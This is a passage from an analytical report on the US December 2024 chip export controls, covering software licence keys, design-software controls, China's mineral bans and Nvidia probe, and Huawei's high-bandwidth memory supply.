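BIS did not discuss perpetual licences, whose keys have no expiry date. A customer that already has such a key can keep running the same version of the software without anything more from the vendor, so there is no new export to control. But if the vendor has tied the key to one computer, the customer will need another key when it replaces that computer. An update is also a new export of software. The vendor may need an export licence to supply either a new key or an update.

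**Dormant features.** Some products work on arrival but contain extra features that the buyer can pay to activate later. Under Note 2 to the paragraph, the keys for these features remain subject to BIS's older policies, which vary between categories of the control list. An added feature can also move a product into a stricter classification. A vendor probably could not successfully argue that a renewal activates a dormant feature, because an expired program no longer works and BIS had in mind products that were already working.

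### Why BIS called this a clarification

Section 734.19 previously covered only "access information", such as passwords, network access codes and decryption keys that open encrypted software or technology. Anyone sending this information needed authorisation if they knew it would release the contents without a required licence. BIS acknowledged that the section did not otherwise address software licence keys. A vendor could therefore have argued that renewing a customer's licence key did not export any controlled item, because the customer already had the program and the key contained no part of it.

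BIS called the new paragraph a clarification, which implied that vendors should already have been treating keys this way. BIS said exporters needed to understand which items it controlled. The label could matter for renewals before December 2024, because a new requirement would normally apply only to later renewals. BIS would still have some difficulty penalising an earlier renewal, because its regulations had not addressed the point. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* also uses the word "clarification", but lists the provision among the rule's major features.

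BIS asked the public whether it had described the treatment of keys effectively and whether it should address other ways of controlling access to software, and it invited comments on dormant features. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025), submitted on behalf of about 270 American companies, objects to one of the new controls on design software but does not mention keys. ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for design-software companies, presented the same treatment of keys at a webinar in June 2026.

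### Software that gets more out of older machines

The package also added software to the control list. Three entries cover software for developing or making chipmaking tools: 3D992 for the stricter class of tools, 3D993 for tools in 3B993, and 3D994 for the ion implanters and measuring machines in 3B994. Other entries cover software that designers and factories use to make better chips with the tools they have.

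**Computational lithography** software predicts how light will distort a pattern on its way from the mask to the wafer. At very small sizes, corners become rounded and the ends of lines shrink. One technique, optical proximity correction, changes the shapes on the mask so that the distorted image is closer to the intended one. Inverse lithography starts with the desired result and calculates a mask that would produce it. The software can also find and correct places where the pattern is likely to fail.

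The gain shows up in the formula BIS uses for the smallest feature a scanner can print. The formula's factor of 0.25 is the theoretical limit for dense lines in a single exposure, which factories find hard to approach. With a factor of 0.35, an immersion scanner would print 50 nm features (0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35). To reach 40 nm, the factory would have to lower the factor to 0.28. BIS wrote that computational lithography could bring deep-ultraviolet scanners that use 193 nm light below 40 nm. Its earlier control had covered this software only for EUV.

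**Design software for multipatterning** helps designers assign each shape in a pattern to a mask. Two shapes that are too close for the scanner to print together have to go on different masks. If three shapes are too close to one another, two masks are not enough, and the designer has to move a shape or add a third mask. An advanced chip has billions of transistors, so nobody could find all these conflicts by hand. The software lets a company use an older scanner to make chips that a better scanner could print in fewer steps.

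**Design software for multi-chip packages** lets engineers arrange several chips in one package and test how they will work together. Using several small chips instead of one large one can partly make up for a factory's high defect rate. If a factory averages 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, about 20% of its 800 mm² chips will work (e^−1.6), compared with 67% of its 200 mm² chips (e^−0.4). A company can test the small chips before packaging and combine four that work. It will lose some in packaging, and sending signals between chips takes time and power, but it gets far more usable silicon from each wafer. Designers also have to plan the processor and package together when they add HBM.

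In 3D993, BIS also included software that speeds up controlled scanners, to match its control on physical add-ons.

### Who needs a licence

BIS treated packaging design software more strictly than computational lithography software. Vendors need a licence to send software in 3D992 to any customer in China. The control-list licence requirement for 3D993 and 3D994 applies only to Footnote 5 entities, although restrictions on particular uses cover many other sales.

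The most important of these for designers is a new paragraph in section 744.23. It requires a licence for any electronic design software subject to the EAR, however basic, if the seller knows a customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip that will be made in Macau or a D:5 country. The paragraph also covers software that simulates how transistors are made and behave, and related technology.

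This restriction depends on where the chip will be made, not where the designer works. An American vendor needs a licence to supply design software to a German company designing a 7-nanometre processor for production at SMIC. The restriction does not apply if a Shanghai company is designing a similar chip for production in Taiwan.

The table below assumes that the software is subject to the EAR and that, except in the last row, the customer is not on the Entity List.

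| Customer in China | Packaging design software (3D992) | Multipatterning and computational lithography software (3D993) | Ordinary chip design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory known to make only ordinary chips | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Factory whose chips may or may not be advanced | Licence | Licence | Licence if it is in the electronics category of the control list |
| Designer of an advanced chip to be made in Taiwan | Licence | No licence | No licence |
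| Designer of an advanced chip to be made in China | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Footnote 5 entity | Licence | Licence | Licence |

It leaves out older controls, including 3D006, which ESD Alliance describes as covering certain design software for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type.

The rule on software keys extends these controls to software that customers already have. A licence requirement can arise after the software is supplied because the customer is listed, which is the example BIS gives, or because the software receives a new control number. Suppose an ordinary Chinese electronics company subscribed to packaging design software in 2023, before the vendor needed a licence to supply it. Since 31 December 2024, the vendor has needed one to renew the key, even though the company is not on any list and may never design an advanced chip. BIS would review the application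 case by case unless a restriction on the user or the use applied.

### The complaint that 3D992 is too broad

BIS described the packaging entry as a control on software that handles complex three-dimensional layouts and runs advanced simulations of weakened signals and electromagnetic interference. The legal text has a lower threshold: it covers electronic design software intended for integrating multiple chips if the software can do floor planning (deciding where each part goes) and can design or simulate the chip and package together.

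The US-China Business Council wanted BIS to add the words "specially designed" to the entry for packaging software. The EAR defines this term, which generally narrows a control by excluding items with certain other uses. According to the council, BIS had made that change for software used to develop or produce tools. The council warned that the packaging software entry could cover ordinary computer-aided design programs and general-purpose simulation software for consumer electronics.

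The warning seems overstated for a general-purpose simulator, which was not designed for integrating chips and may have no floor-planning function. It is more convincing for a large design suite that includes packaging as one of many features, because the text does not make clear whether the whole suite falls under 3D992. The council's wording would not remove all doubt. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reports that chip companies had already asked BIS to clarify "specially designed" in an earlier control on design software.

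### How far BIS can enforce the rule

Keys are easier to police than spare parts because the vendor issues them and knows when each one expires. Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany supply most of the world's advanced design software. BIS can therefore stop many official renewals by regulating a few companies, without inspecting anything in China.

Keys that customers already hold are harder to control. If a program checks its key on the customer's own server, the vendor may be unable to withdraw it early. A company that expects to be listed can buy a longer subscription in advance. Short bans also have little effect. If customers' three-year keys expire at an even rate, a six-week ban would affect only about 4% of those customers. The temporary licence requirements for design-software sales to China in 2025 were therefore a poor test of a lasting ban on renewals.

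A customer might also alter a copy of the program so it no longer checks for a key. Section 734.19(b) gives BIS no practical way to stop such a copy from running in China. BIS published no estimate of unauthorised use when it issued the rule, so the extent of that use is unclear. An altered copy is least useful for work that changes quickly. Computational lithography software, for example, has to match a particular factory's process, and engineers need to recalibrate it as that process changes. Without the vendor's updates and support, they would have to do more of the recalibration themselves.

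While the 50% ownership rule is suspended, a listed company might also use software that an unlisted subsidiary has subscribed to. That would be unlawful, but the vendor may find it hard to tell which company's engineers are using it.

ESD Alliance advises that providing software as a service does not inherently involve an export, although downloading software or creating technology with the service may be controlled. A customer who works entirely on the vendor's servers might therefore receive neither a program nor a key. The vendor could end that customer's access immediately, but the rule on software keys might not require it to. Vendors often cannot cut off access this way when a customer has an offline key. Other restrictions on online services could still apply, such as those on US persons who support advanced Chinese factories.

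Chinese software is the most lasting way around the rule. BIS listed the design-software company Empyrean in December 2024, but the listing restricts Empyrean's purchases and does not stop it from selling to Chinese customers. The two new foreign direct product rules do not cover foreign-made software either. BIS partly closed that gap for 3D992 by requiring US persons to get a licence before they ship or service equivalent software for China, even if the software is outside US law. A European vendor with no American staff on the project would not face that restriction.

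Some indirect evidence suggests that export controls send business to Chinese suppliers. In the US-China Business Council's member survey, 48% of respondents said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of the controls. But the figure covers all kinds of products, so it does not show how many customers have changed their design software, and the respondents have an interest in looser rules. Switching is probably easiest for companies that design ordinary chips, because their needs change slowly. Companies working on advanced chips have more to lose from an expired key, because they need software that keeps up with new manufacturing processes.

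## China's retaliation in the following week and its later course

On 2 December 2024, the day BIS issued the package, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised to protect Chinese interests. On 3 December the ministry banned exports of several minerals to American buyers, and four Chinese industry associations warned against American chips. On 9 December China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

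| Measure | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | 3 December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | 3 December 2024 | In force |
| Industry associations' warnings | 3 December 2024 | Never binding |
| Antitrust investigation of Nvidia | 9 December 2024 | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, no final decision |

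The associations represented chipmakers, carmakers, and internet and telecommunications companies. They said American chips were no longer safe or reliable and told Chinese companies to be cautious about buying them. The US chip industry's association called this inaccurate. The complaint about reliability had some basis because BIS had just shown it could suddenly cut off a customer, but the associations gave no technical evidence that the chips were unsafe.

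The effect of these warnings on sales is hard to separate from that of later government pressure. In July 2025, for example, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits.

### The minerals and who depends on them

The ministry's Notice 46, which CSET (2024) translated, prohibits exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users or for military purposes. It also bars, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and requires stricter checks on the users and uses of graphite.

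Most of the figures below come from annual summaries by the US Geological Survey (USGS): Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) and Klochko's *Antimony* (2026). The 60% share for germanium is from Kumar and Kotasthane's *Lessons from China’s Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (2026).

| Mineral | Main uses | China's share of world production | US dependence on imports | Share of US imports from China, 2021–24 |
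|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radio and radar chips, power electronics, lasers, LEDs | 99% | 100% | 18% of metal |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites | About 60% | More than 50% | 41% of metal |
| Antimony | Flame retardants, lead-acid batteries, ammunition | About 36% of mining | 86% in 2024 | 55% of metal and oxide |

Superhard materials include synthetic diamond, which manufacturers use for cutting and grinding. Graphite goes into the electrodes of lithium-ion batteries.

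The 18% figure for gallium understates American dependence on China. Japan, Germany and Canada also sell the metal to the United States, but they mostly refine or recycle material from China. The US Defense Department held a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited by United Nations University.

The gallium ban was a greater threat to makers of radar and communications equipment than to memory companies. Fortune (2024) wrote that manufacturers need gallium to make HBM, but HBM consists of silicon chips, and the uses of gallium that Schnebele lists are in devices made from gallium compounds. Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, cite an estimate that one THAAD missile defence battery requires about 77 kg of gallium.

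### Resale through other countries

The notice also threatens legal action against anyone in any country who passes the restricted Chinese minerals on to American buyers. Thomson Reuters called this new in Chinese export regulations.

The clause in the Chinese notice covers a Japanese trader who buys Chinese gallium and sells it to a factory in Arizona. US law has much the same rule for a Japanese company that resells an American chip to China. The US foreign direct product rules go further by also covering foreign-made goods, and the Chinese notice has no equivalent. It is unclear whether wafers that a Japanese company made from Chinese gallium would still count as Chinese.

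China moved much closer to the American model in October 2025. It claimed authority over some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if they were made using Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended those rules a month later.

Even when a foreign trader has no assets in China and is hard to prosecute, China can refuse to license that trader's next purchase, which is a serious threat to a company that needs gallium.

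### Trade and prices after the ban

USGS estimates for 2025, the first full year after the ban, differ widely between the minerals.

| Item | US imports, 2024 | US imports, 2025 | Average price, 2024 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg | $439 per kg | $580 per kg |
| Gallium arsenide wafers | 152,000 kg | 110,000 kg | Not given | Not given |
| Germanium metal | 21,000 kg | 7,000 kg | $1,991 per kg | $4,100 per kg |
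| Germanium dioxide | 11,000 kg | 17,000 kg | $1,281 per kg | $2,500 per kg |
| Antimony oxide | 24,000 tonnes | 39,000 tonnes | $10.24 per lb (metal) | $25 per lb (metal) |

American companies more than doubled their imports of gallium metal, although Hart and Funaiole found that direct imports from China nearly stopped after March 2025, apart from a single shipment of about 3 kg in July. Most of the replacement supply came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recycle gallium from manufacturing waste. In July 2025 an American company reported that some Chinese suppliers were evading the ban by labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries.

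China's exports of unworked gallium to all countries fell by 94% in 2025, which reduced supply well beyond the United States. Prices outside China reached a record $1,850 per kg in April 2026, more than three times their level at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady. That gap is the clearest sign that export restrictions, rather than a worldwide shortage, caused the increase.

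US imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds, which Tolcin attributes to China's export ban. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, probably because buyers feared new tariffs on Canadian goods. Combined imports of the two fell by a quarter, from 32,000 to 24,000 kg.

China's germanium exports were already falling before the ban. Its exports to all countries fell from 36,656 kg in the first nine months of 2023 to 18,787 kg in the same months of 2024, under licensing, and 7,520 kg in the same months of 2025. Belgium and Germany, both important suppliers to the United States, bought about half of the 2025 total. Some of that germanium may have gone on to American customers, but these figures don't show whether it did.

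The price of antimony nearly doubled before the ban, from $8.91 per pound in July 2024 to $17.50 in November, according to USGS's *Antimony* (2025). China had announced a licensing requirement in August. The price peaked at $27.50 in June 2025 and fell to $20.30 by November. Crux Investor, an investment website, put it at $14.50 in June 2026 and attributed the fall mainly to weaker demand and new supply.

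US imports of antimony oxide rose by more than 60% despite the ban. The vendor Expert Market Research reports that American buyers turned mostly to Chinese material rerouted through Thailand, Belgium and Mexico. Rerouting plausibly explains part of the increase, but Belgium and Thailand were already significant suppliers, so not all of these imports were necessarily Chinese in origin.

Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China failed to gain lasting leverage because the bans raised prices without reducing American consumption. For gallium, they rely on USGS figures showing that consumption rose from 18,700 kg in 2024 to 19,000 kg in 2025. But those figures seem to leave out most of the gallium imported in wafers. Gallium arsenide is about 48% gallium by weight, so the wafers imported in 2025 could have contained about 53,000 kg of gallium, nearly three times the reported consumption. Wafer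 imports fell by more than a quarter that year, although they had fallen much further in 2023.

There is even less evidence on germanium, because the USGS has published no consumption estimate for any year after 2021. Kumar and Kotasthane infer from stockpiles, recycling and lower exports that American users had enough. They may be right, but the import figures alone cannot rule out shortages at particular companies. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American gallium supplier, said in its fourth-quarter 2025 results that a shortage of scrap was limiting its growth.

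### The official estimate of economic cost

Shortly before the ban, Nedal Nassar and colleagues at the USGS estimated what a complete halt in China's net exports of gallium and germanium would cost the United States. Their model, described in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), first calculates the resulting prices and supplies, allowing for stockpiles and spare capacity elsewhere. It then uses data on what American industries buy from one another to find the smallest overall change in economic activity consistent with the reduced supply.

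| Minerals cut off | Estimated loss of US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01 billion to $1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion |

A loss of $3.4 billion is about 0.01% of US GDP, but it is very large compared with the value of the minerals. American companies paid only about $15 million for imported gallium metal in 2025, but they put small amounts of it into much more valuable products. USGS (2024) expected semiconductor manufacturing to bear more than 40% of the loss.

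Events only partly matched the scenario. China banned sales only to the United States, and American buyers found gallium elsewhere. The model predicted that germanium prices would rise by 26%, but the average price roughly doubled in 2025. The estimate therefore indicates the risk rather than the actual loss, and the USGS does not appear to have published a later figure for that loss.

### The truce and the deadline of November 2026

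US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. China then suspended the mineral clause until 27 November 2026. It kept the ban on exports to military users, as well as the older licensing rules, which apply to exports to every country.

The White House described a larger concession, saying China would issue general licences for these minerals and rare earths, amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's suspension notice did not mention the 2023 rules.

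Gallium exports had still not recovered when Trump visited China in 2026, according to Hart and Funaiole. They suggest that the cause might be a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, or a wish to favour Chinese manufacturers or to keep bargaining power. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States, a pattern that a backlog would not easily explain. AXT said its American customers counted as "dual use", so the military clause that China never suspended may explain some of the delay.

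As the truce neared its end, both governments extended it by two months. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that it would run until 10 January 2027 instead of 10 November. China extended its side of the truce on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). On 24 November its Commerce Ministry separately extended the suspension of the mineral clause from 28 November to 27 January.

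In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese trade researcher called the extension a sign of goodwill. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, stressed in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing and the military ban remained. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, which could complicate another extension. If China does nothing, the mineral ban will return on 28 January.

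### The Nvidia investigation

Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion, gaining technology that lets thousands of processors work together. The purchase needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, which imposed seven conditions and kept two secret. The published conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and to keep its products compatible with competitors', according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

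In September 2025 the regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law and the conditions. It said it would investigate further before deciding on penalties (JURIST, *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe*, 2025). Nvidia later told investors that the findings concerned its compliance with US export controls, which had forced it to sell less powerful products in China. By that account, Nvidia could not fully satisfy both governments, because US law required it to treat Chinese customers differently.

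The White House said after the Busan meeting that China would take steps to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. More than a year later, the regulator had not announced final findings or an end to the case. Nvidia has been able to apply to have the Mellanox conditions removed since April 2026, but they remain in force until the regulator formally lifts them.

The conditions also caused political problems for Nvidia in Washington. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, said that Nvidia's general counsel had disclosed a promise not to move critical technology to the United States in return for approval of the deal. Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applied, and Reuters could not establish whether it was one of the secret conditions.

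### Retaliation or existing policy

China began preparing the legal means for a mineral ban long before December 2024. It announced export licensing for gallium and germanium in July 2023, graphite in October 2023 and antimony in August 2024, according to Global Trade Alert's timeline. These rules required exporters to identify their customers and let officials refuse licences. New Chinese regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December 2024, a day before the US package.

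The timing and target of the ban nevertheless point to retaliation. Notice 46 came one day after the US package and named the United States, whereas the licensing rules covered exports to every country. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* calls the ban the first Chinese mineral restriction aimed at the United States alone, and the first direct response to technology controls. The second claim is open to question because China announced the gallium and germanium rules three days after the Netherlands published new limits on chipmaking tools, and the graphite rule three days after BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023.

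China officially justified the ban on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, and Notice 46 does not mention the package. But those concerns would not explain why it acted that week. Most likely, China had built up the licensing system partly for such disputes and took the package as an occasion to use it.

The same reasoning applies to Nvidia. US controls had limited what the company could sell in China since 2022, so the regulator could have begun its investigation two years earlier. The conditions gave it a legal basis but do not explain why it waited until a week after the package.

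### Whether it changed US decisions

Despite China's first round of retaliation, BIS tightened the package's rules on memory factories and foreign-made tools six weeks after the mineral ban.

China gained more from its controls on rare earths, which it introduced in April 2025 and broadened that October, than from its mineral ban. In July 2025 the United States lifted its temporary restrictions on design-software sales after China agreed to release rare earths, and in November it suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the Busan truce. The truce left the December 2024 package in place. The mineral ban may have added to the pressure, but the United States made these concessions only after China had restricted rare earths.

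The truce also did not stop new US controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the AI chip restrictions of November 2026 as a new test of the relationship. China extended its suspension of the mineral ban only five days after those restrictions took effect, so it did not treat every new control as a reason to retaliate. The administration has been reluctant to add more Chinese companies to the Entity List, possibly to protect the truce, but its reasons are not public.

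The mineral ban had a more direct effect on US spending. In 2025 the US government awarded $29.9 million for a plant in Louisiana to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste, and conditionally awarded $80 million for an antimony mine in Idaho. It has also launched Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals. Hart and Funaiole expect the new gallium projects to reach full capacity no earlier than mid-2027, and warn that large government purchases before then could worsen the shortage.

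## China's supply of high-bandwidth memory since the rules

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About half of the 2026 chips will probably contain no HBM. Epoch AI matched each chip model to the memory that Huawei could have obtained for it.

| Ascend model | Estimated units, 2026 | Likely memory |
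|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Mostly Samsung HBM left over from 2024 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and Wuhan Xinxin |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

By this estimate, Huawei will put HBM into about 750,000 chips, slightly fewer than in 2025, and Chinese factories will supply less than a third of them. All of the growth comes from the 950PR. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. The split is much less certain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative.

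### The stockpile of late 2024

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the four weeks between the announcement of the HBM control and the compliance date of 31 December 2024. It puts Samsung's direct sales at 11.4 million stacks in all, and the total from every supplier and route at 13 million. Washington and the press had signalled the control for months, and Samsung had memory to spare because it had won little business from Western makers of AI processors.

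Samsung made these sales before the new control applied to it. Sales to Huawei itself were already restricted, because BIS had put the company on the Entity List in 2019. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

Most of the stock was HBM2E, in eight-layer stacks of 16 gigabytes each. HBM2E's bandwidth density is well above the control's limit, so buyers had good reason to hurry, although Patel and colleagues describe the control as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

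An Ascend 910C holds 128 gigabytes, or eight of these stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips, which is also SemiAnalysis's figure. That assumes every stack ends up in a working chip. If packaging ruins one chip in five, as Epoch AI assumes, the stock is enough for 1.3 million. The 7 million stacks from December alone could have supplied 875,000 chips before losses, more than Huawei made in 2025.

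To estimate what was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumed that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, had reached Huawei. It then subtracted about 7.6 million stacks, including packaging losses, for the chips Huawei had already made. These were 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would supply another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI added 150,000 chips to that figure because it believed smuggled memory had been used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

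The remainder depends heavily on the first assumption. If 90% of the stacks had reached Huawei, 4.1 million would have been left, enough for 410,000 chips instead of 280,000.

Epoch AI's analysis does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate of the stockpile's size, because it starts from the same 13 million figure and probably took it from SemiAnalysis. There is separate evidence that Huawei used foreign memory. TechInsights took apart several 910C processors and found an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). But a handful of chips cannot show how many stacks Huawei bought.

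SemiAnalysis expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out during 2026, after which Huawei will depend on Chinese factories and smugglers.

### CXMT's progress through three generations

CXMT has moved on to newer generations of HBM before producing the older ones in volume. It had already given customers HBM2 samples when TrendForce relayed reports that low-volume production would begin by mid-2025. By October 2025 it had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples, made with its 16 nm process, to Huawei and its partners. Li wrote that CXMT planned large-scale production for 2026.

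Digital Today, a Korean outlet, cites reports that CXMT would devote 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, a fifth of its capacity. It also cites DIGITIMES's judgement that mass production in 2026 was unlikely. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of the year. In July, CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably, according to SemiAnalysis's assessment in The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026).

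A month later, on 31 August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that CXMT was making HBM3E, in small quantities. The chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were already testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027, according to Reuters' summary, *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*. The Investor noted that CXMT had not disclosed whether its HBM3E had passed customers' tests.

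The most detailed account is Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on 28 October and citing two unnamed sources. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it would probably cost more than foreign products. CXMT had also sent customers a second version meant to raise the yield.

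Low yields are a particular problem for HBM because a fault in any layer can spoil the stack. If a factory attaches each of eight layers successfully 90% of the time, only 43% (0.9^8) of its stacks will work, even if every layer worked before stacking.

On 7 December, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) described limited production as under way. It names no source and repeats the yields from October, so it adds little evidence that the planned production had begun. On 25 November, Downing (2026) had written in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet had HBM in volume.

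These accounts are compatible, because a factory can make samples and small batches for months before it produces in volume. It is harder to explain why The Information described CXMT as already producing HBM3E in August, while Reuters described limited production as still to come in October, but the August output was probably samples. Sales figures also suggest there was very little Chinese HBM before then. Reuters cites Counterpoint Research's revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, which, after rounding, leaves no measurable share for CXMT.

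Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks high. Each chip would need four stacks, so Huawei would have to receive 960,000 working stacks even if packaging wasted none. Epoch AI derived the 240,000 figure from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT sets aside for HBM, not how many stacks it delivers.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. Ordinary memory is so profitable that in July CXMT was pricing some server modules above Samsung's and had refused Huawei a discount, according to a Reuters report cited by The Korea Times. CXMT can afford to lose money on HBM for a while, but making HBM takes wafers that it could use for ordinary memory, which sells well.

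### From wafers to AI chips

The number of good stacks divided by the number in each chip sets a ceiling on how many accelerators China can make. The following estimate applies this to CXMT, with these inputs:

- **Wafers.** CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month, SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026, which Epoch AI takes as the rate at the end of the year. That is 360,000 in a full year.
- **Layers.** A 300 mm wafer holds about 500 memory layers if each has the 11 × 11 mm footprint of Micron's HBM3E. With eight layers in a stack, a year's wafers could make 22.5 million stacks if nothing failed.
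- **Stacks per chip.** The Ascend 950DT has four.
- **Packaging.** One finished chip in five fails, as in Epoch AI's estimate for the stockpile.

| Yield of HBM | Good stacks | Ceiling before packaging losses | Ceiling after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 million | 1.1 million chips | 0.9 million chips |
| 30% | 6.8 million | 1.7 million chips | 1.4 million chips |
| 50% | 11.3 million | 2.8 million chips | 2.3 million chips |
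| 70% | 15.8 million | 3.9 million chips | 3.2 million chips |

CXMT could raise the ceiling by half by improving its yield from 20% to 30%, without buying new machines. But if it started only 10,000 wafers a month, every figure in the table would fall by two-thirds. The calculation also assumes that the reported yield covers the whole process up to the finished stack. If Reuters' sources meant only the individual layers, further losses in stacking would lower the ceiling.

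The table shows CXMT's output for all customers over a full year at the rate it might reach at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2026 is much lower, mainly because it assumes that CXMT would start far fewer wafers earlier in the year and that turning a wafer into a finished AI chip would take five months. Those two assumptions alone cut Epoch AI's estimate by three quarters.

The number of AI chips Huawei can make from a given supply of memory also depends on the chip's design. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. The same number of stacks would supply up to 500,000 of its 950DT chips, which use four stacks each instead of eight, provided that Huawei's suppliers can make the larger and faster stacks the 950DT needs.

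### Huawei's own memory

Huawei has said that its 950 series uses two of its own HBM technologies, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) noted that Huawei has not said where or how they are made, and in late November Downing still described the source as unnamed.

HiBL 1.0 is probably not HBM in the usual sense. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes per second. Epoch AI also examined a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM's fine wiring. It concluded that Huawei most likely uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory common in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts, the first stage of answering a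 user's request, where slow memory matters less.

The 950DT is harder to explain without real HBM. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second from four stacks, or about 1,000 GB/s each, between standard HBM3 (819 GB/s) and Micron's HBM3E (1,200 GB/s). The test results reported in October may imply that CXMT's product is closer to HBM3 in bandwidth, in which case it might only just meet the 950DT's specification or fall short.

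CXMT is still the most likely Chinese supplier. Another candidate is Wuhan Xinxin, the chipmaker that BIS allowed to keep buying older equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions* mentions an earlier report that Wuhan Xinxin was working on HBM. Epoch AI assumes that the company makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Smuggled Korean stacks would also fit the 950DT.

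Huawei could design an HBM stack and have other companies make its layers, so the brand name on a stack does not show who made them. Huawei plans to present its own HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. It could publish that design without identifying the factory.

Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own Korean HBM for the 960DT. According to Stan's summary of The Information's report, this is because Chinese memory makers cannot produce enough. Epoch AI does not expect the 960 series until 2027, so the request suggests that Chinese supply will remain short. Customers who buy the memory themselves also take on the price risk and much of the legal risk.

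### What prices show about scarcity

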